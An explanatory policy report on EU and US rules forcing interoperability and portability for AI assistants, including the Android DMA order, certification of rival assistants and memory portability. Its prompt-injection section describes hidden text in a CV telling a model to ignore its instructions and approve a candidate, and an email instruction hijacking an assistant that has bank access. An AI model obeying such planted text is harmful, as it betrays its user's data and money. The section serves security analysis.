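# Mandated interoperability and portability for AI assistants, and the consequences for safety

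## What can be required of an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose AI service that answers a person's requests and may act for them in other software. Governments have begun to make rules on how easily people can switch assistants and what a rival assistant may access on a phone or inside an app. Regulators have applied similar rules to telephone companies and banks. But an assistant holds intimate information and can send messages or spend money, so a rule that makes switching easier could also give fraudsters more ways to gain access.

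Suppose Marta, who lives in Lisbon and has an Android phone, has used Google's assistant Gemini every day for a year and wants to switch to another company's. She would leave behind a year of conversations, some of them unfinished, and the assistant's memory, which is what it stores about her between conversations, including conclusions it has drawn itself. Providers build this memory from more than the chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. According to *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), Gemini can also use Gmail, Photos, Search history and past chats once the user grants access.

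If Marta has set up Gems, versions of Gemini with their own instructions for one recurring job, she has to rebuild them elsewhere. Tom's Guide's *I quit ChatGPT* (2026), a first-hand account of moving in the other direction, tells readers to paste a description of their style and tone into each new helper. She must also reconnect her mail and calendar. The new assistant will do less on her phone than the old one did because, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Android reserves voice activation, actions in other apps and a view of the user's context almost exclusively for Gemini.

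A user who switches assistants cannot list everything she loses. OpenAI warns that the memory summary it shows users may omit details, so someone who copies such a summary into a new assistant cannot tell what is missing. Sanglaji, a Google product manager who was trying to attract people to Gemini, concedes that starting over with an unfamiliar assistant "can feel daunting".

### Three separate duties

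Marta's losses come from different places, and no single rule would repair all of them.

When a user switches AI assistants, her conversations and memory stay with the old provider. A data portability duty would require that provider to let her export her data and use it in another service. This is technically simple because, as Bendinelli (2025) points out in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, prompts, memories and projects are essentially plain text. Export and import tools already exist, though Google's transfers the text of old chats without images and files.

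Legislators who impose such a duty still have to decide how often the data must be transferred. A single file is enough for someone who is leaving for good, but a continuous feed, which Bendinelli favours, would keep two assistants equally well informed while their user chooses between them. Legislators also have to decide how to treat the assistant's inferences. Marta told Gemini that she is a vegetarian, but Gemini inferred from her questions that she worries about money. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable memory, holds that any standard must keep facts the user has declared separate from inferences the model has made. If an export mixes the two, the new assistant receives guesses that look like facts, but leaving the inferences out loses part of what made the old assistant useful.

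Suppose that all of this worked. The new assistant would hold every fact that Gemini held, and it still could not wake to Marta's voice or order her groceries through another app, because the maker of the operating system decides which programs may do so. Access for outside services to a platform beneath them goes by the name of vertical interoperability, and here the duty falls on the platform's owner, Google for Android or Apple for iOS. The European Commission imposed it on Google in an order of 16 July 2026. (Horizontal interoperability is a working connection between competing services of the same kind, such as two messaging apps.)

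An assistant may also need access to services that belong neither to its provider nor to the maker of the phone. Marta may want to talk to her assistant inside WhatsApp, or have it buy from an online shop, and the owner of either can block it. A duty to keep interfaces open would apply to those owners. In the clearest example so far, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, banned outside AI assistants from the app, leaving only its own chatbot, and later offered to readmit rivals for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered it to restore access until an antitrust investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's objection that some of the largest companies in the world will use for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. Meta also cited technical pressure, but the Commission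 rejected that argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The duty applies only in the jurisdictions that impose it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp* that on 4 December 2026 Meta told Twin, a Paris start-up, to stop running its assistant on WhatsApp everywhere except the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil.

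A US case has tested whether a shop can keep an AI assistant out. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser logged in to customers' password-protected Amazon accounts and bought things at their direction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts Amazon's complaint that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the practice because Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had allowed. A federal appeals court vacated that injunction on 4 August. The law in question prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports the court's holding that Perplexity does not "access" Amazon's computers through its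 agent. The ruling makes that law harder to use against assistants, but it does not oblige Amazon to keep any interface working for them, as a mandate would.

If the owner of a service is willing, a common standard makes it easy to connect an assistant to it. An integration lets an assistant read from or act in another app or service, and many integrations now run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard developed by Anthropic for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. A calendar's MCP server, the program that offers its tools, might have one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use both. Bendinelli argues that this makes integrations themselves portable, possibly along with their settings, such as permission to read mail but not to send it.

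*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that formal interfaces matter less than they used to, because an assistant can now operate web pages made for people. On WebArena, a test of AI agents on website tasks, the best success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. If the paper is right, a mandate on websites might only need to forbid blocking assistants, without requiring anyone to build an interface. The argument is weaker on phones, where the operating system keeps one app from pressing another's buttons.

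### Why people stay

A switching cost is what a user loses or must spend to move from one provider to another. Someone who changes banks, for instance, has to give the new account number to an employer and a landlord. With an assistant, the cost grows with use. Marta would have lost almost nothing by switching after a week. The Stanford report predicts that switching costs will rise if a handful of model providers come to hold the assistant memory for large numbers of people.

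A network effect, by contrast, exists where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a messaging app does when one's friends join. Assistants have little direct network effect, since Marta's would serve her just as well if nobody else in Lisbon used it, but they may have an indirect one. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, suggests that Google could learn from the interactions of its huge share of users and improve its models in ways that rivals cannot match. The Stanford report instead expects lasting advantage to come less from the size of a network than from an assistant's long history with each user. Which of them is right affects the choice of remedy. Portability erodes an advantage that rests on one person's history, but it does much less against one that rests on everyone's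 interactions. In that case access to users, which Scott Morton wants, would matter more.

Either kind of advantage can help tip a market, which means pushing it past the point where one firm is likely to take nearly all of it. Scott Morton gives the example of internet search, where Google paid phone makers, carriers, browser companies and Apple for default placement, so rival search engines never got enough queries to improve. She grants that competition in AI services is strong today, arguably stronger than it was in search when Google began signing those contracts. But she fears the market could tip quickly, because rivals that Google shuts out of phones for even a short time may not recover.

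Multihoming, the use of several competing services at once, makes a market less likely to tip toward a single provider. A passenger with two taxi apps takes whichever ride is cheaper. Marta can multihome with assistants on a laptop by opening two browser tabs. This is harder on a phone, because she carries only one and Android gives only the default assistant access to AppSearch, its central index of the data in her apps. Scott Morton sees letting a phone listen for several wake words as a partial solution, since Marta could then call one assistant for translation and another for shopping. Marro and Torr cite studies of platform markets in which lower switching costs go with more turnover and stronger rivalry, but they also cite economists who doubt that this holds everywhere.

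### What an assistant has to get past on a phone

Android isolates each app in a sandbox by giving it its own user ID and process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, an app by default lacks the privileges to read another app's data or dial the phone. A permission lets an app do one particular thing outside its sandbox, such as use the microphone. A weather app, for example, needs little more than permission to use the phone's location.

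An assistant that only answers questions is in much the same position as the weather app, but one that acts is not, as the Commission's own example shows. A user asks an assistant to order everything on a shopping list from the local supermarket. The assistant opens the list app in the background and reads it, then opens the supermarket's app and orders each item, working in a separate virtual window and imitating what the user would do by hand. By default, the sandbox blocks one app from reading or operating another in this way, and ordinary permissions, such as those for the camera or contacts, don't cover it.

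A tidier approach is for an app's developer to declare tasks that an assistant may call on, such as "send a message". This limits the assistant to what the developer and the user have chosen to expose, but it works only with apps whose developers have declared such tasks.

An assistant also has to do more than act. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the Android order, describes a loop in which the user must be able to summon the assistant, and the assistant must have the same context Gemini has, be able to carry out the task, and have enough computing resources to do so without a long delay. On this account, a gap at any one stage makes competition on the merits unrealistic. A rival that answers to its wake word but cannot read the screen would have to ask Marta what she is looking at. Access that is good enough for competition therefore has to be deep in several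 places at once.

### Prompt injection

Such access is more worrying because assistants do not reliably follow only their users' instructions. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an assistant reads, so that it follows them as if they came from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do it.

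Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives a single run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process marks one sentence as a command and another as content. Databases had a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it with queries that keep commands and input apart. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely. Filters make attacks harder, as does training a model to put its instructions above anything in the data, but neither rules them out.

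One view is that a language model is best treated as a confused deputy whose weakness can't be fully fixed. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The Android Open Source Project lists this problem among the results of letting apps make their files readable by every other app, which newer versions of Android forbid. An assistant that can read and operate most of what is on a phone gives an attacker far more access to exploit than any file-sharing app did.

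How much harm follows depends on what the assistant can reach. David C measures this by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. Suppose a stranger sends Marta an email containing a hidden instruction. An assistant that can only draft text could at worst produce a bad draft, but one that can also search her messages and operate her bank's app could give away her correspondence or her money. Her supervision may not help much, because, as Marro and Torr note, people who watch an automated system instead of running it become less able to step in when it fails.

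One defence, which David C finds attractively simple, is to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the bank's app, so it could not pay the plumber's invoice that arrived in that email. Paying such invoices is the sort of task Marta wanted an assistant for.

The main positions on mandates differ over who should decide how much of this risk to accept. Some would require the platform owner to give rival assistants the same access as its own and let users choose which to trust. Others would let the platform owner control access, because they think the company that built the sandbox can best judge who should get access. A third group would open access only to vetted services, giving a rival the most sensitive functions once it meets a security standard that applies to everyone. The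 Commission's Android order adopts this approach in part.

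## The rules in force and the European order on Android

The Android order applies the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, adopted in September 2022, less than three months before ChatGPT came out. The DMA imposes duties on gatekeepers, the companies that the Commission has designated as controlling an important route to users. Each designation names particular services. Google's cover Search, Google Play, Maps, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Shopping and online advertising, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Gemini is not among them. The order therefore binds Google as the owner of Android, and uses Gemini only as the benchmark for what rivals should be able to do.

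### The duty in Article 6(7)

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give outside services and device makers effective interoperability, free of charge, with the features of its operating system that its own products use. Rival assistants on Android are therefore entitled to read the screen if Gemini can, but not otherwise.

Antitrust law, on which the Commission relied when it ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp, requires the Commission to show how a company's conduct affects competition, but Article 6(7) does not. In its 2025 decision on Apple's iOS, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, the Commission wrote that the legislator had "explicitly rejected" such a case-by-case inquiry. A gatekeeper can still defend a restriction by showing that it protects the integrity of the system, and the meaning of "integrity" has become the main legal question in the Android order.

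This duty is so general that many details are open to dispute, such as whether a rival's wake word must work while the screen is off. The Commission can settle such points through a specification procedure, which its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* presents as a way of formalising its dialogue with gatekeepers. It has three months to send the company preliminary findings and six months to decide. The Commission does not accuse the company of breaking the law in this procedure and cannot fine it, but the decision is binding. A gatekeeper that ignored it would face a separate non-compliance case, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

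### From the first draft to the General Court

The Commission opened the Android proceedings on 27 January 2026, together with a second set on sharing Google Search data with rival search engines. On 27 April it sent Google its preliminary findings on Android and published draft measures, which other companies could comment on until 13 May. It adopted the final order on 16 July, eleven days before its deadline.

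The order became looser between the April draft and the July text. Wolters Kluwer compared the two and found that deadlines in early 2027 had moved to August 2027, and that the July text added a certification scheme for the most powerful features. The draft also required Google to supply a publishable version of every progress report, including monthly ones. Google must now do so only for the final report on each feature, and for other reports if the Commission asks.

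The draft would also have required Google to create or open an API, a documented interface that other programs can call, so that rivals could register their own wake words. The final order requires only that rivals be able to register them. Wolters Kluwer objects that outside developers can test a documented interface and complain when it doesn't work properly, whereas the Commission will now have to run its own tests to find out whether rivals get what Gemini gets. The looser wording may benefit safety, because Google can choose the design it can best secure, but it also makes that choice harder for others to check.

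Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the Android decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26). Google argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google's senior director of competition used the phrase "irreversible harm" about the other decision, which concerns sharing people's search queries.

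As of early December, Digital Policy Alert listed no further step in the case. An action before the General Court does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Google must still meet the Commission's deadlines. The first of these will almost certainly pass before the court rules.

### Eleven features in four groups

The order covers eleven Android features. The Commission sorts them into four groups, which match the four stages of Wolters Kluwer's loop. Google may require an assistant to have a certificate for five of the features, the restricted ones.

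| Group | Feature | What it allows an assistant to do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open on top of whatever the user is looking at | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake-word detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and share | Yes |
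| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Follow what the user is doing and make suggestions unasked | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that other apps have declared | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change the phone's settings | Yes |
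| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use AI models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer counts twelve features, probably because the draft listed access to Google's own services separately. The Commission now mentions that access under structured integration.

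Developers other than Google can limit what an assistant reaches through centralised access and structured integration, which cover only the data and tasks that both the developer and the user have chosen to expose. Google must open Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone in this way. For screen automation, the European Commission mentions only the user's consent. An assistant may therefore still be able to press the buttons in a supermarket's app even if the supermarket has declared no tasks for assistants. On phones, the order may settle in the assistant's favour the kind of dispute that Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over a website.

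Google must provide all this on every Android phone sold in the EU, whoever makes it, and must give rivals any new functions of these features when its own services get them. It may not limit access to the phone's default assistant, or make users of rival assistants go through settings that Gemini's users never see. Manufacturers do not have to add hardware, so a phone without the chip for wake-word detection will not gain that feature.

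The order leaves manufacturers free to choose which apps come installed, to set the defaults and to charge for both. Scott Morton blames such default deals for Google's dominance in search. A rival assistant will be able to do what Gemini does, but Marta will still have to know that it exists and install it.

### Ordering the usual groceries

Suppose it is September 2027 and Marta has installed a rival assistant on her Android 18 phone. While washing up, she says its wake word and asks it to order the usual groceries.

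The phone recognises the assistant's wake word even when its screen is off. The assistant needs no certificate for this, or to receive the user's voice through the microphone, turn it into text with a model on the phone, or keep working in the background. If the user also keeps a second assistant for translation, she may have to open it by hand, because Google has until August 2028 to let several wake words work at the same time.

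Next the assistant has to work out what "the usual" means. It may know if it has shopped for her before or if she imported her memory from Gemini. Otherwise it has to check her shopping list, and searching the data that her apps keep on the phone requires a certificate. An uncertified assistant could ask her what she wants, or it could read the list if she dried her hands and opened it, because the live contents of the screen count as ambient data.

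The assistant then has to place the order. If the supermarket's app has declared a task such as "add to basket", a certified assistant can run that task. If the app has declared no tasks, a certified assistant can open it in a virtual window, find each item and tap through to the checkout. An assistant without a certificate can do neither. The assistant also needs a certificate to look in her Google Calendar for an evening when she will be at home, and to switch off "do not disturb" so that the driver's call gets through. It would need one too if, the following week, it noticed her writing to a friend about having run out of coffee and offered to order some.

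So an uncertified assistant could hear Marta, talk to her and draw up the list, but she would have to do the shopping herself. That is roughly what a chatbot app can do today, plus a wake word and a live view of the screen. Wolters Kluwer observes that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a rival, so the terms of the certificate matter a great deal to competition.

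They are also mostly the features that could do the most damage if misused. Ambient data is a partial exception, because an assistant that listens and watches can reveal a great deal without taking any action. Google objects to leaving ambient data outside the scheme.

### How certification will work

The Commission presents certification as reserved for exceptional circumstances, though it covers nearly half the features. Google may set conditions only on privacy, security and integrity, which must be objective and the same for everyone. It may not add commercial conditions, such as demanding a share of an assistant's revenue.

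Wolters Kluwer quotes some of the conditions the order allows. The product must be a full assistant, with "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what the user wants. It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which arise when an AI system takes actions by itself. The developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well its assistant resists them. Services that are not AI assistants can apply through a separate process.

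None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold. Wolters Kluwer complains that the Commission can't test for adequate hardening as it can test whether an interface works, and that human reviewers will be slower and less consistent. Better drafting alone wouldn't solve this, because prompt injection has no known complete cure. "Adequately" can therefore only mean that attacks succeed rarely enough, and Google has to propose how rarely. A strict limit could keep out every rival, and might keep out Gemini too if anyone applied it to Google's own assistant. When it comments on the draft terms, the Commission could guard against abuse by asking that the test and Gemini's score on it be published.

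The timetable is tight:

- By 1 February 2027 Google must publish draft terms, on which the Commission and other companies can comment.
- By 1 May 2027 it must publish the final terms and begin to accept applications. Each applicant must have an answer within four weeks.
- By 1 August 2027 at the latest, and with Android 18 if that comes sooner, the features themselves must be available.
- By 1 August 2028 at the latest, with Android 19, several assistants must be able to listen for their wake words at once.

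A developer that applied on the first day would get a result by 29 May, about nine weeks before the features have to be open. A developer that failed would therefore have a chance to fix the fault and try again. But four weeks is a short time to test a complex product thoroughly against attacks. A provider may also replace an assistant's underlying model several times a year, and a new model can resist attacks better or worse than the one that passed. The Commission's explanation of the order does not address such replacements.

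Developers can get their certificate from Google or from an independent certifier. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), writing for Google's Android security team in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, say that apps could gain access through certifiers "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". But Wolters Kluwer, citing the relevant paragraph of the order, reports that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke any certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. If that is right, Google has considerable oversight but cannot veto individual approvals, which could still matter if a certifier were careless.

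Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices can cause users severe and immediate harm. Some such power seems necessary, because if attackers found a way to make a popular assistant empty bank accounts, waiting for a hearing would leave users exposed. But Wolters Kluwer notes that the order does not specify how strong the evidence must be, compares the power to Google's existing tools for disabling apps remotely, and points to those tools' record of false alarms. A small provider wrongly suspended for a week would lose many users, quite likely to Gemini.

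Before the final order, the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that users can control, had asked for the opposite approach. It demanded that access not depend on registering with Google, obtaining its authorisation or signing a contract with it, according to Neowin's *Free Software Foundation Europe pushes EU*. The Commission did not go that far.

### Can users bypass the certificate?

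Kleidermacher and Liderman also write that the Commission requires Google to let users bypass certification entirely. If they are right, any app could obtain screen automation.

The Commission's explanation does not mention a bypass, but it promises that users will "always be able to explicitly consent to access for any of the features", which could describe one. This may mean that Marta can let in any assistant, certified or not, or equally that she has to consent even when the assistant has a certificate. The passage on safeguards favours the second reading, since it allows Google to "limit access" to services that meet its standards, and a limit that any user could lift would have little effect. Wolters Kluwer's commentary, which goes through the certification rules paragraph by paragraph, also treats certification as the only way in and concludes that a rival can't match Gemini until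 it has a certificate.

However, Google has to build whatever the order requires, and its engineers discussed the text with the Commission for months. Its security chiefs would be unlikely to invent a provision in a document that the Commission was publishing. They may be describing something narrower than their wording suggests, such as a setting meant for developers. For now, the claim rests on Google's account.

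Which criticism of the scheme has more force depends on whether users can bypass a refusal. Without a bypass, Google controls whether rivals can offer their most valuable functions, and Wolters Kluwer's worry about discretion is serious. With a bypass, an unfair refusal harms a rival less, because its keenest users can let it in anyway, but a fraudster on the telephone can talk a victim through the same steps. How much fraud this allowed would depend on the design. A setting that takes effect after a day's delay would stop most callers who rely on panic, while a single button marked "allow" would stop hardly any.

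### What counts as integrity

Google can screen its rivals only under the exception in Article 6(7). This lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, as long as it justifies them. The DMA does not define integrity, and the Commission's interpretation of it appears to have changed in sixteen months.

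In March 2025 the Commission specified how Apple must open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. At that time it read the grounds for restricting access narrowly, finding that lawmakers had considered cyber security and data protection but kept only integrity. It also held that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Apple could not refuse a company because it distrusted that company, since trust is a subjective judgement that nobody outside Apple can verify.

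The Android order lets Google set standards for privacy and security as well as integrity, and some of its conditions concern the developer's reputation, which is hard to distinguish from trust. The Wolters Kluwer commentary calls this a "blatant contradiction" and considers two explanations. The Commission may think that certification run by the gatekeeper adds no real friction, which the commentary finds unlikely. Or it may have concluded that assistants that act for their users pose dangers that headphones do not, and therefore need different standards.

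The second explanation is much stronger. When a hidden instruction hijacks an assistant, the assistant uses only functions that the phone has properly granted it, and Android itself keeps working correctly. If "integrity" meant only that the operating system is sound, the hijacking would not compromise it, and Google would have no right to take precautions. The Commission could have left that danger to general law, such as the EU's data-protection rules, but it seems to have given "integrity" a broader meaning.

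That choice has a drawback that the Commission used to justify its strictness in the Apple decision. A gatekeeper with discretion can use it against competitors, and outsiders cannot tell caution from self-interest unless they can verify the gatekeeper's judgements. Google is both judge and competitor under this scheme, as Apple would have been. A rival that Google turned down could cite the Commission's 2025 reasoning against the Commission. The Commission may answer this in its full decision, but when Wolters Kluwer's commentary appeared on 22 July, the Commission had published only the measures, not its reasons.

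The Commission's other decision of 16 July similarly lets Google assess whether a particular recipient poses serious risks to cyber security or data protection before handing over search data. The comparison is imperfect, because people's search queries are sensitive in themselves and the DMA requires Google to anonymise them. Still, in two separate cases on the same day, the Commission trusted a gatekeeper to vet the companies that would benefit.

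### Other laws and bills

The search decision also helps AI assistants directly, because chatbots that offer search can obtain Google's anonymised search data from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. The WhatsApp order helps them too. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, Meta had five working days to restore the conditions that applied before 15 October 2025, under which access was free. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* notes that the Commission did not use the DMA for this order, even though Meta is a gatekeeper.

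These rules require the owners of other services to give assistants access, but they do not require an assistant's provider to let users move their data to another assistant. The DMA's portability rule, Article 6(9), gives users and the companies they authorise free, continuous access to the data they have provided or generated on a designated service, which is the kind of running feed Bendinelli favours. Marta can use it to take her YouTube history elsewhere, but not her conversations with Gemini, because Gemini is not a designated service. For those she has to rely on the general right to portability in Article 20 of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR.

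Designating the assistants themselves would close that gap. The DMA already lists virtual assistants among the services for which the Commission can designate a gatekeeper. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) on the law's first review appeared in April. During that review, the Open Markets Institute and others called on the Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots, according to *A turning point for AI portability* by the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which works with technology companies on moving personal data between services. The law firm Houthoff, discussing the WhatsApp order in *A rare show of force*, writes that assistants do not fall squarely within the DMA, "or at least not yet".

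Some American states are focusing on users' ability to move their own data. Utah passed its Digital Choice Act in 2025, amended it in 2026 and delayed its start to 1 July 2027. DTI describes it as a law about social media. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2169* (2026), an analysis of a similar Californian bill, describes it as also covering what people tell AI models and requiring that they be able to send that material directly to another model. If the committee is right, Utah's law will cover assistants in a way the DMA does not. Opponents of the Californian bill expect Utah to amend its law again in 2027 to make it workable.

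The California bill, as introduced in February 2026, explicitly covers AI providers. They would have to hand over a user's "contextual data" within five days of a request and run an interface through which other assistants could receive updates. Contextual data includes prompts, conversations, files, preferences and whatever the model has inferred about the user, so Marta could transfer Gemini's inference that she worries about money. Social media companies would not have to hand over their inferences. The bill requires the user's consent to every transfer and reasonable security on both sides, but it has no equivalent of Android's certificate for the assistant that receives the data. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet oppose the bill.

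## The case for requiring openness

Access and portability duties are worth their cost only if competition between assistants would fade without them, and at present several strong companies are competing for users like Marta. Scott Morton accepts this but argues that Europe should act anyway. Her reasoning has five steps:

1. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone cannot win them.
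2. The owner of the phone's operating system decides what an assistant can do there, and in Europe Apple and Google supply almost all of these systems.
3. The owner's assistant therefore attracts more users, and its provider can learn from their interactions how to improve it.
4. At some point the market tips, and rivals no longer have enough users to catch up.
5. Antitrust cases take so long that the winner is secure before any remedy arrives.

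She concludes that regulators should impose duties before the market tips, as the DMA allows, and not wait for proof of harm.

### Could the market tip?

Scott Morton takes most of her evidence from search. In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its default deals gave Apple about 36% of search revenue and required makers of certified Android phones to install Google Search and put it on the home screen. Scott Morton writes that American and European authorities tried for more than a decade to discipline Google's conduct in search, largely without success. The exclusion goes deeper with assistants, because a rival search engine worked about as well on a phone as Google's, while a rival assistant cannot act in the user's other apps.

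But Google, which owns Android, is not in the lead so far. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users at the end of May, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million, according to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). ChatGPT leads even though OpenAI has no phone operating system. It also had by far the most users to learn from, but its market share still fell to 46.4%. If learning from users were decisive, its lead should have grown.

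Gemini's growth fits Scott Morton's account better. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, puts Gemini's share of the US app market at 14.7% in January 2025 and 25.2% a year later. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, attributes Gemini's rise to its integration with Android and distribution across Google's other services. But Huang also reports gains in the United States and Japan, where iPhones are at least as common as Android phones, so Android cannot be the whole explanation.

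Scott Morton could reply that these figures describe chatbots, and that an ordinary app can answer questions as well as one with privileged access to the operating system. The system's owner gains a decisive advantage only when people expect an assistant to do things for them, such as ordering groceries. That is a fair reply, but it makes her argument a forecast that nobody can yet check against market shares.

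Other measures show much more concentration. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek took nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huang. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT held more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Someone who opens ChatGPT fifty times a month and Gemini once counts as one user of each, but as fifty sessions for ChatGPT and one for Gemini. The market may therefore be closer to tipping towards OpenAI than user counts suggest. The Android order gives ChatGPT the same new access as it gives start-ups, so a rule meant to restrain Google could also strengthen the market leader.

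Multihoming, or using more than one assistant, slows the market's tipping toward a single provider, but estimates of how common multihoming is vary widely. Alberto reports that one user in five has more than one chatbot app, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, only 17.6% used a single assistant. The survey counted any use in the past six months, even a single try. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) distinguishes trying a second assistant from regularly giving it tasks, and only regular use puts much pressure on the first assistant's provider.

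### Apple, privacy and European start-ups

The Android order does not cover iPhones, where Scott Morton sees Google returning to the other half of its old search strategy, paying Apple. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Gemini. Press reports put Apple's payments at about $1 billion a year. She points out that Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year over search, and could easily raise that sum by enough that it was in effect paying Apple to use Gemini. Because outsiders know few details of the contract, she asks for a separate investigation. Apple has withheld its new Siri from the EU, blaming the DMA.

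Scott Morton dismisses Apple's claim that opening iOS would harm privacy. She argues that users are asking for a product that reads their email and checks their bank balance, that Apple is already letting Google's model help provide it, and that regulators can let platforms set standards for anyone else who wants access. In her view this "effectively demolishes the privacy argument". Her argument answers the objection that rivals would see private data, since the user has asked them to look, but it doesn't address prompt injection, where an assistant obeys instructions in an email that the user never asked it to follow. Because she accepts standards, her position leaves room for that concern and is closer to certification than her tone suggests.

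Scott Morton's last argument is about investment. European companies receive 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and American ones 61%. A founder and her investors can expect more customers if they know her assistant will work fully on every Android phone in the EU. Scott Morton was writing about the April draft, and founders now also have to expect the cost and delay of getting a certificate.

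### Memory as a reason to stay

Even on a fully open phone, Marta would lose what her assistant remembers about her if she switched to another. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, argue that this loss will matter more as AI models become interchangeable. When several models can write an equally good letter, the best letter comes from the assistant that knows whom Marta is writing to. They describe a "context flywheel" in which each conversation or uploaded file improves the results, better results attract more use, and more use brings more data. Like any other provider, OpenAI had an interest in keeping this data to itself. In August 2025, when Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss wrote, it gave outside developers no way to read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with her consent.

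The technical part of their remedy is modest. An assistant that uses MCP to read a calendar could itself act as an MCP server and offer its memory to other assistants. Alternatively, Marta could keep her memory in a separate store that several assistants read and update. Either way, developers would need a common standard for data formats, user consent and security.

A standard would not give providers a reason to use it, so Moure and colleagues also want legal pressure. Large platforms and all major AI providers that hold users' memory would have to open it, free of charge, to accredited developers. The duty would cover what users provide, what services observe about them, and the inferences that shape the service. If that failed, competition authorities could treat a requirement that users keep their memory with the assistant's provider as illegal tying, which means making customers take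 one product to get another.

They concede that open protocols do not prevent a market from tipping toward one dominant company. Anyone may build a web browser or an email service on open standards, yet Google dominates both. MCP may even be helping the largest chatbots by giving them more tools. A company can also support an open standard and still shut out a competitor. Anthropic, which created MCP, temporarily cut off Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models when OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool.

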